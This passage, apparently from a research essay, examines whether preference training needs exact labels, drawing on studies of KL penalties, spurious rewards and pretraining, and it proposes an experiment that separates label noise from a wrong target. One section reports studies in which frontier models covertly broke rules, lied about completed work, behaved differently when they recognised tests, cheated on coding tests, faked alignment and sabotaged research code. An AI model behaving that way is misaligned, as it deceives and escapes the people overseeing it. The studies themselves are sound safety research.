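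Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do not conclude that designers need a complete objective. One of their remedies is to keep the omitted attributes fixed, which is hard when nobody has listed them, and another is to keep changing the objective. At the start of the example, an extra unit of revenue is worth seven times as much as an extra unit of diversity, relative to the resources each uses, so revenue belongs in the objective. At the best point, all four attributes are worth the same by this measure, and the designers should stop or choose new attributes.

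This second remedy needs a robot that wastes nothing, works slowly enough for people to react and lets them change its objective. If the robot may waste resources, the only choice that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off at once. The user can reach the best possible state by combining both remedies, even though the objective is incomplete at every step. In this model, people don't need an exact objective as long as they can see what is going wrong and correct it.

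### What a KL penalty changes

The theorem assumes complete optimisation, which a KL penalty prevents. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do not discuss such penalties, but we can use the formula for the best policy to calculate how much protection one gives. If the learned rewards of all possible answers lie within R points of each other, the best policy makes no answer more than e^(R/β) times as likely as it was under the reference policy.

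Suppose R is 3 and the reference policy gives a certain harmful answer once in a million responses. With β at 1, the trained policy gives it at most about 20 times in a million. With β at 0.1, the limit is a factor of about 10 trillion, which gives no protection. A strong penalty can therefore keep training in the range where a flawed reward still helps, as stopping early does in the table. But a developer who sees only the learned reward can't tell where the best point is.

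The penalty also measures only how much the probability of text changes, regardless of what the text does. If an agent goes from running a destructive command in 1% of cases to running it in 10%, the KL divergence from that change alone is only about 0.14. A harmless change in style could easily produce a larger penalty.

Repeated training weakens the limit further if each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference. Ten such rounds with the same rewards and β at 1 lead to the same policy as one round with β at 0.1. Collecting new labels between rounds could correct the reward, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend, but only if the new annotators notice what the earlier ones missed.

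### Good behaviour that the labels did not supply

The argument also assumes that the labels caused the good behaviour. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt this in *Spurious Rewards*. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's language model for mathematics, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Reward during training | Gain in accuracy | Share of the gain from correct rewards |
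|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 points | 100% |
| Only answers that match a wrong label | 24.1 points | 83% |
| Random | 21.4 points | 74% |

These results alone don't show that a mathematics model can do without correct answers. The random rewards contained no information about mathematics, so the ability must have come from the model itself. The same rewards often failed to help models from other families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

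Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to the Qwen model's tendency to reason by writing computer code without running it, an approach that happened to suit these problems. The share of answers that used code rose from 65% to over 90% during training, even with uninformative rewards.

The researchers attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping, a rule in the training algorithm that limits how much one update can change a probability. With a limit of 20%, a choice with a probability of 5% can rise only to 6%. A choice at 90% would have a limit of 108%, which it can never reach because probabilities stop at 100%. Clipping therefore holds back rare choices more than common ones, and training strengthens what the model already tends to do. When the researchers removed clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved the model.

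A later paper, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), offers memorisation as another explanation. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed more than half of the questions word for word, so it had evidently seen many of them before. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have memorised, only correct rewards gave consistent gains. Both explanations may be partly right, since a model can recall some answers and also benefit from using code more often.

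The Qwen results show that good performance after training on bad rewards is weak evidence about the rewards, unless the experimenter also tests rewards that carry no information. They do not show that chatbots learn nothing from preference labels, because the experiments used automatic rewards for mathematics. By contrast, Gao, Alon and Metzler found that completely random labels slightly harmed models trained with DPO.

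*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) provides more direct evidence that pretraining affects how models behave after preference training. Models pretrained on extra text in which AI systems behave well were better aligned after supervised fine-tuning and DPO than models that had only the fine-tuning and DPO. Adding this text only during the last 10% of pretraining produced most of the benefit. A developer who looked only at the final model could easily attribute some of this improvement to the preference labels.

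Pretraining can protect against poor preference labels, so a model that behaves well isn't proof that the labels favoured the right behaviour. The model may have learned from pretraining what the annotators missed. Pretraining may not help in this way on unfamiliar tasks, where the pretraining data contains little about good conduct.

### Checking the premise in late 2026

Judging whether models behave "broadly well" requires evaluators, and many share the annotators' blind spots. In the earlier length-bonus example, judges with the same bias would have reported a clear improvement at β = 0.25, although the policy was correct no more often than before training.

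Frontier models do not always behave well, either. As of late 2026, developers have themselves reported deception and unauthorised actions by frontier agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools). Two studies from 2025 describe such behaviour in detail.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested models in situations designed to provoke covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or lying about completed work. OpenAI's o3 took such actions in 13% of test runs. Further training reduced this to 0.4%, but the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, so part of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

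In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests and then trained it on some of the company's real coding tasks. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to pretend to be aligned and tried to sabotage research code. Ordinary RLHF on chat prompts made it behave well in chat tests, but the misbehaviour persisted when it worked as an agent. A developer who tested only conversation would have wrongly accepted the second premise.

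These reports do not trace the misbehaviour to label noise. In Anthropic's experiment, automatic tests supplied the reward for coding and reliably accepted the cheating, so the problem did not depend on annotator mistakes. Cleaner preference labels would not have removed the cause, which was a consistent reward for the wrong thing. There is also no established link between mislabelled preferences and the covert actions in OpenAI's study.

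Most ordinary conversations with these models go well, which is real evidence that imperfect training can produce useful behaviour. The second premise holds for familiar requests whose answers people can check, but it is much less secure for agents working on long tasks, where unsafe actions may be rare and hard to notice. Developers are increasingly using the models for such tasks.

### An experiment to separate noise from a wrong target

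None of the experiments with flipped preference labels compares random errors with systematic errors at the same rate while also increasing optimisation and using independent judges. Existing methods could be used to run such an experiment.

Testing whether alignment training needs an exact objective requires a task with known correct answers. Researchers could collect 20,000 questions about long documents, each with a correct and a wrong answer, and keep the answer key from the annotators and models. Suppose the longer answer is wrong in 45% of pairs. The researchers would then make five versions of the labels.

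| Labels | Wrong labels | Labels that name the longer answer | Correct labels where the wrong answer is much longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0% | 55% | 100% |
| Random flips | 20% | 53% | 80% |
| Length errors, spread out | 20% | 75% | 56% |
| Length errors, concentrated | 20% | 75% | 0% |
| Coin tosses | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The researchers create spread-out errors by reversing 44% of the labels in pairs where the longer answer is wrong. They create concentrated errors by reversing every label in the 20% of pairs where the wrong answer is longer by the greatest margin. Both versions favour length equally often, but only the concentrated errors reverse the majority within a recognisable group of pairs. Comparing them would show whether errors that consistently favour length are harmful in themselves or mainly when they make the worse answer the majority choice.

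The rest of the experiment has four steps.

1. Train reward models and policies on each version, using at least two model families and five random seeds. Also keep a policy with no preference training, to measure what pretraining and supervised fine-tuning supply.
2. Increase the optimisation gradually. Lower β from 1 to 0.05, and use best-of-N selection with N from 1 to 1,024. The KL divergence for best-of-N is about log N − (N − 1)/N, or 5.9 at the largest N, so the researchers can plot both methods on the same scale.
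3. Score the answers with the hidden key, with experts who have the full documents and plenty of time, and with ordinary annotators who have three minutes. Nobody who judges an answer should know which labels produced it.
4. Test each policy on at least 800 questions. Near 50% accuracy, the difference between two policies then has a standard error of about 2.5 points, before counting variation between training runs.

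A further version could test omissions by having annotators judge answers without access to the cited passages. The researchers would then count the false citations. If these became more common only as optimisation increased, that would match the pattern Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell predict.

The experiment could distinguish between several explanations that the current evidence leaves open. It would not test a system that can manipulate its raters, which is the case Yudkowsky worries about most.

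| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Concentrated length errors do no more harm than random flips, even under the strongest optimisation | Training can tolerate at least some wrong targets, which would support the original argument |
| Both do similar harm at first, but the concentrated errors do far more as optimisation increases | The good behaviour depended on limited optimisation |
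| Spread-out errors do little harm and concentrated ones do a great deal | Reversed majorities matter more than a shared direction alone |
| Coin-toss labels improve the policy almost as much as correct ones | The model already had the ability, and the labels did not supply it |
| Ordinary annotators report improvement while the hidden key shows decline | The annotators share the bias that the labels taught |
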